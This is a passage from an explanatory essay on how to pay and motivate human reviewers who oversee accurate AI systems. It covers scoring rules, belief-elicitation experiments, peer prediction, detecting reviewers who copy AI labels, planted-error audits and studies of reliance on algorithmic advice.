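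Evidence also tends to arrive in pieces, and the overseer has to decide when to stop gathering it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents work by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg that studies this problem with a coin of unknown bias. An expert has to state the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow, and today she may flip it as often as she likes at a fixed cost per flip. If every bias is equally likely at the start, her best prediction after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The first flip moves her prediction from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, which is worth 1/36, or about 0.028, under the quadratic rule. After ten flips with five heads, the next flip is worth about 0.0015. If an AI had already reported the results of ten flips, she would have only small gains like this to work for.

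Neyman and colleagues derive an "incentivization index" for proper scoring rules, which measures the expected error of an expert's final prediction when the expert keeps flipping a coin for as long as it pays. They then find the rule with the lowest index. This helps in choosing a rule for someone who starts out ignorant, but an overseer who sees an accurate AI's answer starts out nearly certain, so the same rule may not be best for her.

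Employers are more likely to pay for a month's work than for one question. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022), an agent can put effort into several tasks. One family of rules adds up the scores for the separate tasks and limits the total to between zero and the budget. Unless the designer chooses the separate rules carefully, these limits can make a false report profitable even though the rule for each task is proper. An employer who added up quadratic scores and set a minimum pay of zero could therefore lose the guarantee that honest reports maximize expected pay.

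Most of this work assumes that people care only about their average pay. Someone who dislikes risk may shade her report towards 50%, because under the quadratic rule a report of exactly 50% earns 0.75 for certain. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) examines which rules keep such a person honest, and which of those give her the strongest incentive to observe a signal. It is enough to search among proper rules, which make honesty optimal, because for any other rule there is a proper one with an equally strong incentive.

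### How people respond to scoring rules

Experimenters usually deal with risk aversion by paying people in chances of winning a prize. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) traces this "binarized scoring rule" to Smith (1961). *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) popularized a version in which people win a fixed prize if their prediction error is smaller than a random number. With quadratic error, the chance of winning equals the quadratic score, so anyone who wants the best chance of winning should tell the truth, whatever their attitude to risk. Hossain and Okui found that their rule outperformed the plain quadratic rule, and *Replication* (Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh, 2020) confirmed the result in a design where each participant saw only one of the two rules.

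Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, then tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest. Such tests normally fail because nobody else knows what a person believes, so they told their participants, students in Pittsburgh, what to believe. A computer picked a red or a blue urn with a stated probability, such as an 8 in 10 chance of red, and the students reported the chance that it had picked red. Any figure other than the one shown counted as a false report. Each student did this ten times for a prize of $8, and all were told that accurate reports gave them the best chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what else they learned about the payments.

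| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all questions | False reports when the stated chance was not 50% | Reports moved towards 50%, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning for every report | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A verbal description of the procedure | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
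| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Students who saw the exact incentives gave nearly twice as many false reports as students who saw none. Another group started without this information and learned their chances of winning after each round. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

The payments suggest why. A student who knows that red has an 80% chance and says so wins with probability 96% if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. If she says 70% instead, her chance of winning falls by 5 points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. This lowers her overall chance from 84% to 83% and costs her 8 cents on average, but it can look like a good trade if she doesn't weight the two cases by their likelihood. One student explained that stating 50% gave "a 75 percent chance of getting the $8 anyways".

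Danz and colleagues also asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of lotteries without mentioning beliefs. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest chance of winning, and where red had a 20% chance, half of them chose a pair closer to the centre. In an online test of the plain quadratic rule, 39.2% of reports were false when people saw the incentives and 25.6% when they didn't, a similar result to the main experiment.

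The bias towards the centre is a serious problem for a company that wants to use an overseer's doubts. Danz and colleagues estimate that when people who saw the incentives knew a probability was 80%, they reported about 71% on average, a shift of about 29% of the way towards 50%. A reviewer who did the same while copying the AI would appear to have found evidence against it. The bias can also hide real differences between people. In a separate experiment on competition, men were 15 percentage points more confident than women who performed equally well that they had come first in their group. When participants saw the exact incentives, the gap shrank to 4 points and was not statistically significant.

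Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (*Replication Report*, 2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias, which supports the calculations but adds no new participants. Lehmann (*Replication*, 2025) planned to repeat the experiment with 140 people at a conference but recruited only eight.

The main challenge comes from *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, in which Healy and Kagel had pairs of students discuss their answers by chat and read the transcripts for signs of deliberate misreporting. Each student also answered alone. Under the binarized rule, with the incentives on the screen, 96.6% of individuals correctly reported a known chance of 60%, and 84.8% correctly reported 50% for a coin flip. Among students who saw no incentives, the shares were 92.1% and 93.7%. In the chats, 18 of 61 pairs either experimented with the payoff calculator or departed from a belief they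 had stated, but Healy and Kagel attribute most errors to confusion, especially on hard questions.

They suspect that the design of the screen explains much of the disagreement. The Pittsburgh students moved a slider while the payoffs changed beside it, whereas Healy and Kagel's students typed in a number. Some of the bias may also have nothing to do with payment. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a bias towards the centre that they could not attribute to flawed incentives or hedging. But this can't fully explain the Pittsburgh result, because the bias there disappeared when students didn't see the payoff figures.

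Healy and Kagel's most revealing test used a version of the linear rule described earlier, under which people who are 60% sure do best to claim certainty. Claiming certainty would have raised their chance of winning from 52% to 60%, yet 89.8% of individuals reported 60%. Many people apparently report honestly because they were asked, and the payment formula makes little difference.

Paying nothing for accuracy may even work better. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule with asking people what they believed, for no reward. The rule took people more time and effort and led to larger errors. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by the same research group, even people who were good with numbers did no better under the rule. Some judges in scalable-oversight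 experiments have also found a quadratic score confusing.

Healy and Kagel recommend a simpler procedure, the price list. For each whole percentage from 1 to 100, people choose between winning $8 if the event happens and winning $8 with that probability, and the experimenter carries out one of the choices at random. The percentage at which they switch reveals their belief. People can more easily see that lying can't help, because a lie only gives them the option they like less in some of the choices. But a misreport lowers expected earnings by half as much as under the binarized rule, so the reward for gathering evidence is also half as large.

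Healy and Kagel would explain the payments in the instructions, keep them off the decision screen, and tell people that the truth maximises their expected earnings. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) are more critical. In *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, they conclude from a review of experiments that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest reports. Both positions are about getting people to report a belief they already hold. An overseer also has to form one, and a scoring rule can motivate her to do that only if she notices how much more she would earn with better evidence. If the company hides the payoffs to keep her reports honest, she can't see what she would gain by looking for the AI's mistakes.

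## Paying overseers when nobody knows the right answer

A company needs to know the right answer to apply a scoring rule, and it often doesn't when the AI knows more than its overseers. The company can instead compare an overseer's report with her colleagues' reports, a sample of settled cases, or later events. An overseer who copies the AI may also do well on these comparisons.

### Paying for agreement with colleagues

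Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, studied people who rate a product whose true quality nobody will learn. Paying a rater whenever her report matches the next rater's would encourage her to lie. In their example, half of all products are good, and raters have a good experience 85% of the time with a good product and 45% of the time with a bad one. A rater who has had a bad experience should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will have a good one, so she would report a good experience to improve her chance of being paid.

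Their alternative, peer prediction, turns her report into a forecast of the colleague's report:

1. She reports a good or a bad experience.
2. The company calculates how likely this makes a good report from the colleague. The answer is 71% if she reported a good experience and 54% if she reported a bad one.
3. The colleague reports, and the company scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

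Under the logarithmic rule, a rater who truthfully reports a bad experience scores 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 on average. If she falsely reports a good one, she scores 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75. She does better by being honest, as long as her colleague is honest too. The company can multiply the scores until they cover her effort, and add a fixed sum so that she never owes money.

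Suppose the reviewer and a colleague answer yes/no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. (The calculations about her, here and below, are original and use invented figures.) If yes and no are equally likely, peer prediction amounts to paying more for a match than for a mismatch. Two honest reviewers match on 58% of questions and two who guess do so on 50%, so a match has to pay $6.25 more than a mismatch to cover 50 cents of effort per question.

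If a reviewer and her colleague can both see the answers of a 95% accurate AI, they can copy it, match each other every time and do no work. The reviewer should copy even if her colleague is honest, because the AI's answer matches an honest colleague's on 68% of questions, while her own answer matches on only 58%. Once the AI is more accurate than she is, its answer also predicts her colleague's better than her own does, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

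Miller and colleagues discuss a similar problem with "yes-men", raters who have an opinion of their own but also some idea of what the next rater will say. No scoring function can extract only the opinion from such raters. Miller and colleagues also show how to fund each rater's score from another rater's so that a group can't make money by colluding, but reviewers who copied the AI together would still save themselves the effort of reviewing.

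*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) credits Prelec (2004) with the idea of asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum scores the prediction for accuracy. To score the answer, it takes the share of people who gave that answer, divides it by the geometric average of the shares people predicted, and takes the logarithm of the result. People therefore gain by giving an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

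This method handles a visible AI answer better, because people take that answer into account when they predict what others will report. Suppose a large group of reviewers see the 95% accurate AI's answer and report their own views. When the AI is wrong, 70% of them reject its answer, although on average they predicted that about 33% would, and each reviewer who rejects it scores about 0.74. When the AI is right, 30% reject its answer, against an average prediction of 32%, and each of them loses about 0.06. A reviewer whose evidence contradicts the AI thinks there is an 11% chance that it is wrong. She expects to gain about 0.03 by rejecting its answer and to lose about 0.06 by repeating it.

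But reviewers can still all copy the AI. If everyone copies and expects everyone else to, the AI's answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero, and all the predictions are perfect. When the two parts of the score have equal weight, the group's total is always zero, so honest reviewers earn no more on average than copiers, who skip the work. Gao and colleagues note that the original serum also needs an infinitely large group to guarantee an honest equilibrium, though later versions work with small ones.

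They prove that the weakness is general. In their main example, students grade each other's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes careful reading, but students could instead base their grades on length and formatting, which they can see at a glance. For any payment rule that uses only the students' reports and requires no prior knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, there could be a class in which glancing produces the same pattern of reports as careful reading. The rule would have to pay the same for both, and since glancing takes no effort, every student would be better off if they all glanced.

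Gao and colleagues prefer spot checks. Students grade essays, and a teaching assistant grades a random share of the same essays. The students earn marks for agreeing with the assistant on those and a flat amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, rewarding students for agreeing with each other on the unchecked essays doesn't reduce the number of checks needed. The proof covers every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of. If the other students only glance at the essays, a careful student loses the marks for agreeing with them, and the checks have to make up for that loss as well as for her effort.

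The proof assumes that careful work agrees with the checker often enough to be worth the extra effort. An accurate AI breaks this assumption, because the reviewer is right 70% of the time on her own but would be right 95% of the time, with no effort, if she copied the AI. Gao and colleagues point out that if a free signal matched the truth perfectly, no amount of checking would induce anyone to work, and there would be no reason to want them to.

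### Paying only for agreement beyond the AI's answer

The company knows what its AI said, so it can stop paying for agreement that comes from copying it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, designed such a score to find crowd workers who pass off a language model's labels as their own. For yes/no questions, it is

(match on the same question) − (match across two different questions with the same AI answer)

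where each bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The second bracket compares the worker's answer to the first question with a colleague's answer to another question. When there are more than two possible answers, the company first estimates which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance, and counts those as matches.

When the AI says yes, two reviewers who copy it both say yes. On these questions, their answers match as often across different questions as on the same one, so they score zero. Honest reviewers match slightly more often on the same question than across different ones, because they have looked at the same evidence. The table gives honest reviewers' average score and the scale at which it is worth 50 cents.

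| AI accuracy | Matches on the same question | Matches across questions | Honest reviewer's average score | Scale at which honest work pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 50% | 0.08 | $6.25 |
| 90% | 58% | 55.1% | 0.029 | about $17 |
| 95% | 58% | 56.5% | 0.015 | about $33 |
| 99% | 58% | 57.7% | 0.003 | about $158 |

At these scales, honest reviewers earn 50 cents a question on average and copiers earn nothing. But pay depends heavily on luck. With the 95% accurate AI, an honest reviewer would earn $500 on average for a thousand questions, with a standard deviation of over $400. She would also earn nothing, however hard she worked, if all her colleagues were copying.

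Reviewers can also consult an AI other than the company's. Suppose a second AI is also right 95% of the time and disagrees with the first on 6% of questions. Two reviewers who copy the second AI score 0.113 on average, over seven times as much as honest reviewers. To rule out every form of cheating, Zhang and colleagues must assume that the company's AI answers account for nearly everything the cheaters' answers have in common with the truth and with each other. For reviewers who copy or guess on some questions and work honestly on the rest, a weaker assumption is enough. It is that, once the company's AI answers are taken into account, two honest reviewers agree more closely than two copiers do, and more closely than a copier and an honest reviewer do.

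They tested these assumptions on ratings of 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers, with labels from five language models. The stronger assumption failed because even two independent sets of answers from the same model had more in common than a third set could explain. The weaker one generally held when the company and the cheaters used the same model. In one comparison, GPT-4's labels agreed with human labels more closely than two experts agreed with each other, but the experts' agreement was higher after controlling for a second set of GPT-4 answers.

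Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. On the comparisons between AI answers, their score ranked a random real worker above a random cheater 85% of the time, against 70% for the same method without the allowance for the AI. On the social media comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points. If the company doesn't know which AI the cheaters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each worker against several AIs and keeping the lowest result. Nobody in these tests was paid according to the score, so the results show that the score can detect copying but not that it motivates people to work.

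The method is meant for tasks where human judgment is the standard. Zhang and colleagues warn that it may reward the wrong agreement if AI far surpasses people. With the 95% accurate AI, two honest reviewers would both reject the AI's answer on about 110 questions in a thousand, and the AI would be right on about 86 of those. The subtraction cancels the pay for mistakes that coincide by chance, but not for mistakes with a common cause, such as a misconception that both reviewers learned from the same textbook.

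A developer can apply peer prediction to the AI models instead of the reviewers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer higher the more it helps an expert predict another model's answer. But models with similar training may share mistakes, and a shared mistake also helps the expert predict the other answer.

### Audits and planted errors

Suppose that experts establish the right answer in a random share *a* of cases, and the reviewer's pay depends on those. Her expected stake on each case is *a* × S, so a check pays when

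a × S × [(1 − q)d − qf] > c

As before, q is the AI's accuracy, d is the share of errors a check catches, f is the share of right answers it overturns, and c is its cost. With the 90% accurate AI, a 50-cent check with d = 0.5 and f = 0.02 was worth making only if at least about $16 was at stake. If the company audits one case in twenty, about $312 must be at stake on each audited case. With the 99% accurate AI, the check isn't worth making at any stakes, with or without audits.

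The company has to audit answers the reviewer approved as well as those she rejected, or she could avoid audits by approving everything. It needn't audit them all at the same rate. Gao and colleagues suggest that varying the rate based on what people report might expose lazy reporting more cheaply.

If the AI is 99% accurate and the company plants errors in 5% of cases, 5.95% of the answers the reviewer sees are wrong, and checking is worth her while again at stakes of about $46. But these stakes have to apply to every case, and the company doesn't know the right answer in the cases where it hasn't planted an error.

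Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by paying the bonus only on planted errors. But on yes/no questions, a real reviewer could reverse every answer unread and collect every bonus. The company can prevent this by mixing in answers it knows are right and paying her to leave them alone. Suppose a thousand cases include 50 planted errors and 50 answers known to be right, and she earns a reward for each of these hundred that she judges correctly. Reversing everything then earns her no more than approving everything, and checking becomes worth her effort at a reward of about $21. The company spends about $1.54 a question, however accurate the AI is. Her rejections would still need a second look before they took effect.

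So far the evidence for the scheme comes from simulations. Yin and colleagues applied it to data from an opinion survey and protein research, using simulated workers who respond to pay exactly as the theory predicts. It cut the labelling budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data, compared with schemes that pay for accuracy alone.

Real reviewers might recognise the planted errors. Yin and colleagues describe two ways to get them. The company can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Or it can reuse past AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but they are limited in number and include only errors that someone caught, so an overseer who trains on them gets no practice with errors that people usually miss.

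Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers face the same difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of four types at three levels of severity, spread them thinly over several copies of each paper, and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms. The study notes that its errors may not resemble natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

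These results suggest another way to earn the bonus by copying. A reviewer could run the AI's work through several other AI systems and report whatever they flag, without forming her own judgment. The company may still benefit if those systems find genuine errors, but it could run them itself for less. And if the reviewer relies only on what they flag, nobody looks for the errors that all the systems miss.

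Somebody trustworthy also has to plant the errors and keep track of them. *It Takes Two* (2024) describes the "Verifier's Dilemma" in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, where checking other people's entries costs more than it earns when almost nobody cheats. Earlier designs inserted deliberate errors, but a network without a central authority can't easily establish who judged them correctly. *It Takes Two* instead uses peer prediction among the verifiers. A company that employs its reviewers can keep its own record of the planted errors, so it doesn't have to rely on the reviewers agreeing with one another.

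### Later outcomes and expert review

Some answers eventually prove right or wrong, as when faulty machine-written code crashes a program or a patient returns with a missed fracture. Miller and colleagues accept that paying people based on such outcomes works when the outcomes are available, but they list several obstacles. The outcome may come too late to motivate anyone, or only the product's owner may see it. It may also depend on the rating itself. Their example is an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate, which ensures that the outcome agrees with her negative rating. Similarly, if a reviewer rejects a piece of code, nobody runs it, and the company may never learn that it was sound. If the company paid only on the outcomes it could see, it would penalise the reviewer for approving bad code but never for rejecting good code.

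A more expensive expert can give a verdict sooner and also examine rejected answers. But the expert may defer to the AI too. A second reviewer must also be motivated to make an effort and be honest, as Miller and colleagues say of systems in which people rate each other's ratings.

Suppose the company pays the reviewer for agreeing with an expert who has seen the answer of the 90% accurate AI. The expert endorses all of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. When the reviewer catches an error, the expert sides with her 60% of the time and with the AI the other 40%, so her advantage from rejecting the answer is, on average, only a fifth of the stakes. She still loses the full stakes whenever she overturns a right answer. When the company knew the truth, checking was worth her while at stakes of about $16. Now it isn't worth her while at any stakes, and it would become so only if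 the expert caught more than 68% of the AI's errors.

Now suppose the expert answers without seeing the AI's answer and is right only 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's or the reviewer's. The reviewer's gain from catching an error and her loss from overturning a right answer both shrink by the same proportion, and checking becomes worthwhile for her at stakes of about $39. This expert gives her a reason to check, despite being less accurate than the expert who saw the AI's answer and was right 96% of the time.

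## Economic experiments on pay, feedback and reliance on decision aids

The calculations so far assume that an overseer who works harder also judges better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested that assumption with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. The students first answered two questions with no bonus on offer. They then answered two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either $1.30, a normal sum for a laboratory experiment, or $130, more than the median participant earned in a month. A random draw decided which of these last two answers counted toward the bonus.

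The questions had correct answers that many intelligent people miss. In the cognitive reflection test, participants had to work out the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but the intuitive answer is 10. In the card questions, participants chose which of four cards to turn over to find out whether a rule such as "every even card is green on the back" is true. In the base-rate questions, they judged how likely an illness is after a positive test. The card and base-rate questions each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

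| Task | Right answers at $1.30 | Right answers at $130 | Extra time at $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | 48% | 35% |
| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | 8% | 47% |
| Base rates, as counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% | 30% |
| Card rule, as checking ages in a bar | 59% | 62% | 28% |

Only the gain in cognitive reflection is statistically significant. The sample was large enough to rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract tasks, but a gain of 14 points or more remains possible on the two intuitive versions. A further task tested anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. The students knew the number came from their phone number and year of birth. At $130 they spent 24% longer on their estimates, but the number influenced them as much as before.

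Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and students of experimental economics to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% when the bonus rose from nothing to $1.30, and by another 25% when it rose from $1.30 to $130. But the smaller bonus didn't even make people take longer, though this comparison is less reliable because everyone answered the unpaid questions first. Within each pay level, an extra minute on a question was associated with about one percentage point more right answers. Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people distrust a first impression, which is enough to solve the bat-and-ball problem, but doesn't help them find the right way to look at a harder one.

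One of their base-rate questions has the same structure as the reviewer's decision when she thinks she has found a mistake. A woman has a positive mammogram. In her age group, 1% of women have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Her chance of having cancer is only about 8%, because healthy women far outnumber ill ones, but most people give a much higher figure. When the reviewer works beside a 99% accurate AI, most of the mistakes she thinks she has found are also false alarms, about 20 out of every 25 in the earlier example. If she reasons as the students did, she will overrule the AI in most of these cases, and a month's pay probably won't change her mind.

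Camerer and Hogarth had reached a similar conclusion in 1999, when they reviewed 74 studies of how pay affects performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped where effort leads fairly directly to accuracy, as in recalling items from memory or doing clerical work. It did little where people had to discover a principle such as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Oversight includes both kinds of work. A reviewer checking whether the items on an invoice add up to the total will catch more errors if she tries harder, but one who can't follow a physics argument may gain little from rereading it.

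### Pay that drew people away from a good rule

Trying harder can also lead an overseer to reject a good answer from an AI. In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), participants looked at students' grades and predicted which students had won honours. They also had a simple rule that was right about 70% of the time. Participants who could earn money for accuracy followed the rule less often than those who couldn't, and their predictions were slightly worse. Feedback after each prediction also reduced use of the rule.

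People might do this because a rule that is right 70% of the time fails on six students in twenty, and anyone who wants to get all twenty right will look for the exceptions. Unless they can tell which students are exceptions, overruling the rule will make them less accurate. A participant who overruled the rule on a random 30% of students would be right on 58% of all students (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if she had always followed it.

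In a second experiment, Arkes and colleagues asked participants questions about baseball. Those who knew a lot about the game were more confident than those with moderate knowledge, but they used the rule less and did worse.

In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, Ashton (1990) studied how financial incentives, feedback and a requirement to justify answers affected auditors who predicted corporate bond ratings, some of them with a decision aid. These pressures tended to help auditors who worked unaided, but they undermined the aid's benefit. An abstract for a later study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, describes both sets of results as a paradox in which money seems to encourage people to make an unproductive effort of their own when they could rely on the algorithm.

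### Pay that increased reliance

The full version of that later study, *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite. Its 1,489 participants estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb flats in Vienna from a photo, a description, review scores and a map. About a third worked alone. The others made an estimate, saw the prediction of an algorithm trained on real listings, and then gave a final estimate. Participants received either a fixed sum, pay based on their own accuracy, or pay based on their rank against other participants.

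The study measures reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the algorithm's figure, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 60 and settles on 80 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The table shows how each form of accuracy-based pay changed behaviour compared with fixed pay. The weights are for people who received ordinary AI advice, and the times are for all participants.

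| Change compared with fixed pay | First flat | Flats 2–5 | Flats 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, performance pay | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Weight of advice, tournament | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Seconds per flat, performance pay | +15 | +5 | +3 |
| Seconds per flat, tournament | +13 | +4 | +4 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except the tournament's effect on the weight of advice for the first flat. The extra effort faded quickly, but participants continued to rely more on the algorithm. This increase in reliance also looks sensible, because the algorithm's estimates were far more informative about prices than the participants' own. In a regression predicting the true price from both estimates, the algorithm's estimate had a weight of 0.85 and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.05.

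Among people who received advice, performance pay added 6.4 seconds to the first estimate, made before the advice appeared, and less than a second to the final one. The longer first estimates were no more accurate, and people then gave them less weight. Participants who knew advice was coming spent about six seconds less on their first estimate than people who worked alone, and performance pay closed most of that gap.

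The early abstract reported that incentives also improved performance, but the published analysis gives weaker support for this. Tournaments reduced errors somewhat on the first five flats, while performance pay had no measurable effect at any stage. Access to the advice reduced errors several times as much as either pay scheme. Greiner and colleagues suspect that differences between participants hid the benefit of greater reliance. In a simulation where every participant weighted the advice by their group's average, performance pay did reduce errors.

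Greiner and colleagues told half of the people who received advice that the algorithm also incorporated the views of five experts on Viennese property. Like performance pay, this description increased reliance, especially among people on fixed pay. For the first flat, performance pay added 0.14 to the weight of ordinary AI advice but only about 0.03 to the weight of advice that included the experts' views. People who already found the advice credible may have needed less incentive to use it.

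### Feedback and experience of failure

Overseers might rely on an AI more wisely if they could see how often it was right. Green and Chen tested this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). Online workers predicted either how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be rearrested before trial, or how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. They had an algorithm's risk estimate to help them and were paid according to the Brier score of their own predictions. The study compared several ways of presenting the algorithm's estimate, and in one condition participants learned the outcome after each prediction.

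Some of the conditions improved predictions, but under every condition, including feedback, participants couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they didn't rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. In *Disparate Interactions*, an earlier study with 554 participants and the same kind of payment, Green and Chen found that people did worse than the algorithm even when they could see its prediction. Seeing the prediction also led them to raise their estimates of risk for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

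People learn slowly from outcomes when their task is to estimate a risk. Suppose each defendant in a group has a 30% chance of missing court, and the algorithm's estimate is 30% while a participant's is 40%. (This is an original calculation with invented figures.) The algorithm is right, but whenever a defendant misses court, the participant gets the better score. After 25 defendants, she would still have the better total score about one time in three. A reviewer who checks yes/no answers would learn faster, but if the AI were 99% accurate, she would have only one failure per hundred answers to learn from.

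Training can show people failures they would otherwise rarely see. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated process-control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Before accepting a diagnosis, participants could look up the readings needed to verify it. During training, half saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the other half were only told that it could be wrong. Later, those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked more of the relevant readings, but still not all.

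At the end of the experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the participants who followed it tended to be those who checked least. But some who checked too little didn't follow it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training changed how people checked than that it protected them from errors. Measuring checking directly is useful for oversight because, when the aid is right, people's final decisions don't show whether they looked at the evidence. With only 24 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain.

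### Paid fact-checkers who saw the AI's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment combined payment, a proper scoring rule and feedback. Fact-checkers saw the AI's stated probability before they began work on a statement, and they could search the internet, which the AI could not. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had simply repeated the AI's assessments.

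The two figures are similar only because gains and losses cancelled out. When the AI gave a 50% chance that a statement was true, and so offered no help, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave less than about 33% or more than about 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance.

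Participants overrated their own information. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. Practice made them faster but hardly more accurate, even though they received feedback.

In a second stage, new participants judged statements under five different arrangements, and the AI or the participant made the final decision.

| Arrangement | Final accuracy |
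|---|---|
| People decide everything without seeing the AI's assessment | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact assessment | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels of AI confidence | 72.5% |
| The AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest without seeing its assessment | 74.7% |
| The AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% |

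People made better decisions overall when they saw the AI's assessment, but they put in somewhat less effort. When people decided every case, they consulted outside sources on 63% of statements if they saw the exact assessment and on 69% if they didn't. But when the AI decided the cases where it was confident, hiding its assessment on the remaining cases reduced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. A company could therefore have had people judge the uncertain statements without seeing the AI's assessment, with almost no loss of accuracy. Those judgments would have contained new information, because the assessments of people working without the AI correlated only weakly with the AI's own (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

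Every participant had the same incentives, so the experiment can't show what effect the money had. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) suggests that good incentives may lead participants in such studies to adopt the motives of the people whose role they are playing. Thirty-five cents for a correct verdict only weakly reproduces a professional fact-checker's motives, but the Nairobi results give little reason to think that a much larger sum would have corrected the overconfidence.

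### Why pay can move reliance in either direction

Pay based on accuracy made people work longer in Vienna, as the very large bonus did in Nairobi. It increased reliance on the aid in the task about flats but reduced it in the task about honours students. The quality of the advice doesn't explain the difference, since both groups would have done well to follow their aid. But the aid's errors may have been easier to see in the honours task, where a yes/no rule was plainly wrong about three students in ten, than in the flats task, where the estimated price was nearly always a little off but seldom absurd.

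How heavily a task punishes errors may matter for a similar reason. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1989) called tasks that punish errors heavily "exacting", and distinguished this from the difficulty of working out how a task's variables are related. They found that incentives improved performance when the task punished errors lightly and harmed it when the task punished them heavily. Paid participants in the older experiment might have been more anxious to avoid the rule's failures because an honours prediction, unlike a price estimate, cannot be nearly right, but nobody has compared the two tasks directly.

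Knowledge and overconfidence changed the effect of pay less than the baseball results would suggest. Greiner and colleagues split their participants by how well they knew Vienna, and performance pay increased reliance by about the same amount in both groups (0.08 for those who knew it well and 0.10 for the others). Pay increased reliance by 0.15 among participants who were not overconfident and by 0.08 among those who were, so overconfidence may have weakened the effect but didn't reverse it.

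A more promising explanation is that the effect of pay depends on whether accepting the advice saves work. In the accept-or-solve model, higher stakes reduce deference by making that saving less important. Participants saw the honours students' grades and the rule together, so they could apply the rule without further thought. Money gave them a reason to think, and they probably overrated what thinking would achieve, so they moved away from the rule. The flat-price participants had already done their thinking when the advice arrived, so accepting it saved them no effort. Whatever held them back, perhaps attachment to their own figure or doubts about the algorithm, now cost them money.

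If this explanation is right, the same bonus could make a reviewer defer less to the AI when she sees its answer at the start, and more when she sees it after recording her own. Deference would do less damage in the second case because the company would still have her first answer. Testing the explanation would require an experiment that varies both the pay and when the advice appears, and none of these experiments did that.

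## Experiments on holding people accountable

Companies can also ask overseers to explain their decisions. An employer can do this without knowing the correct answer, and most employees already expect such questions. Psychologists studied accountability long before modern AI and found that it can improve people's thinking, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

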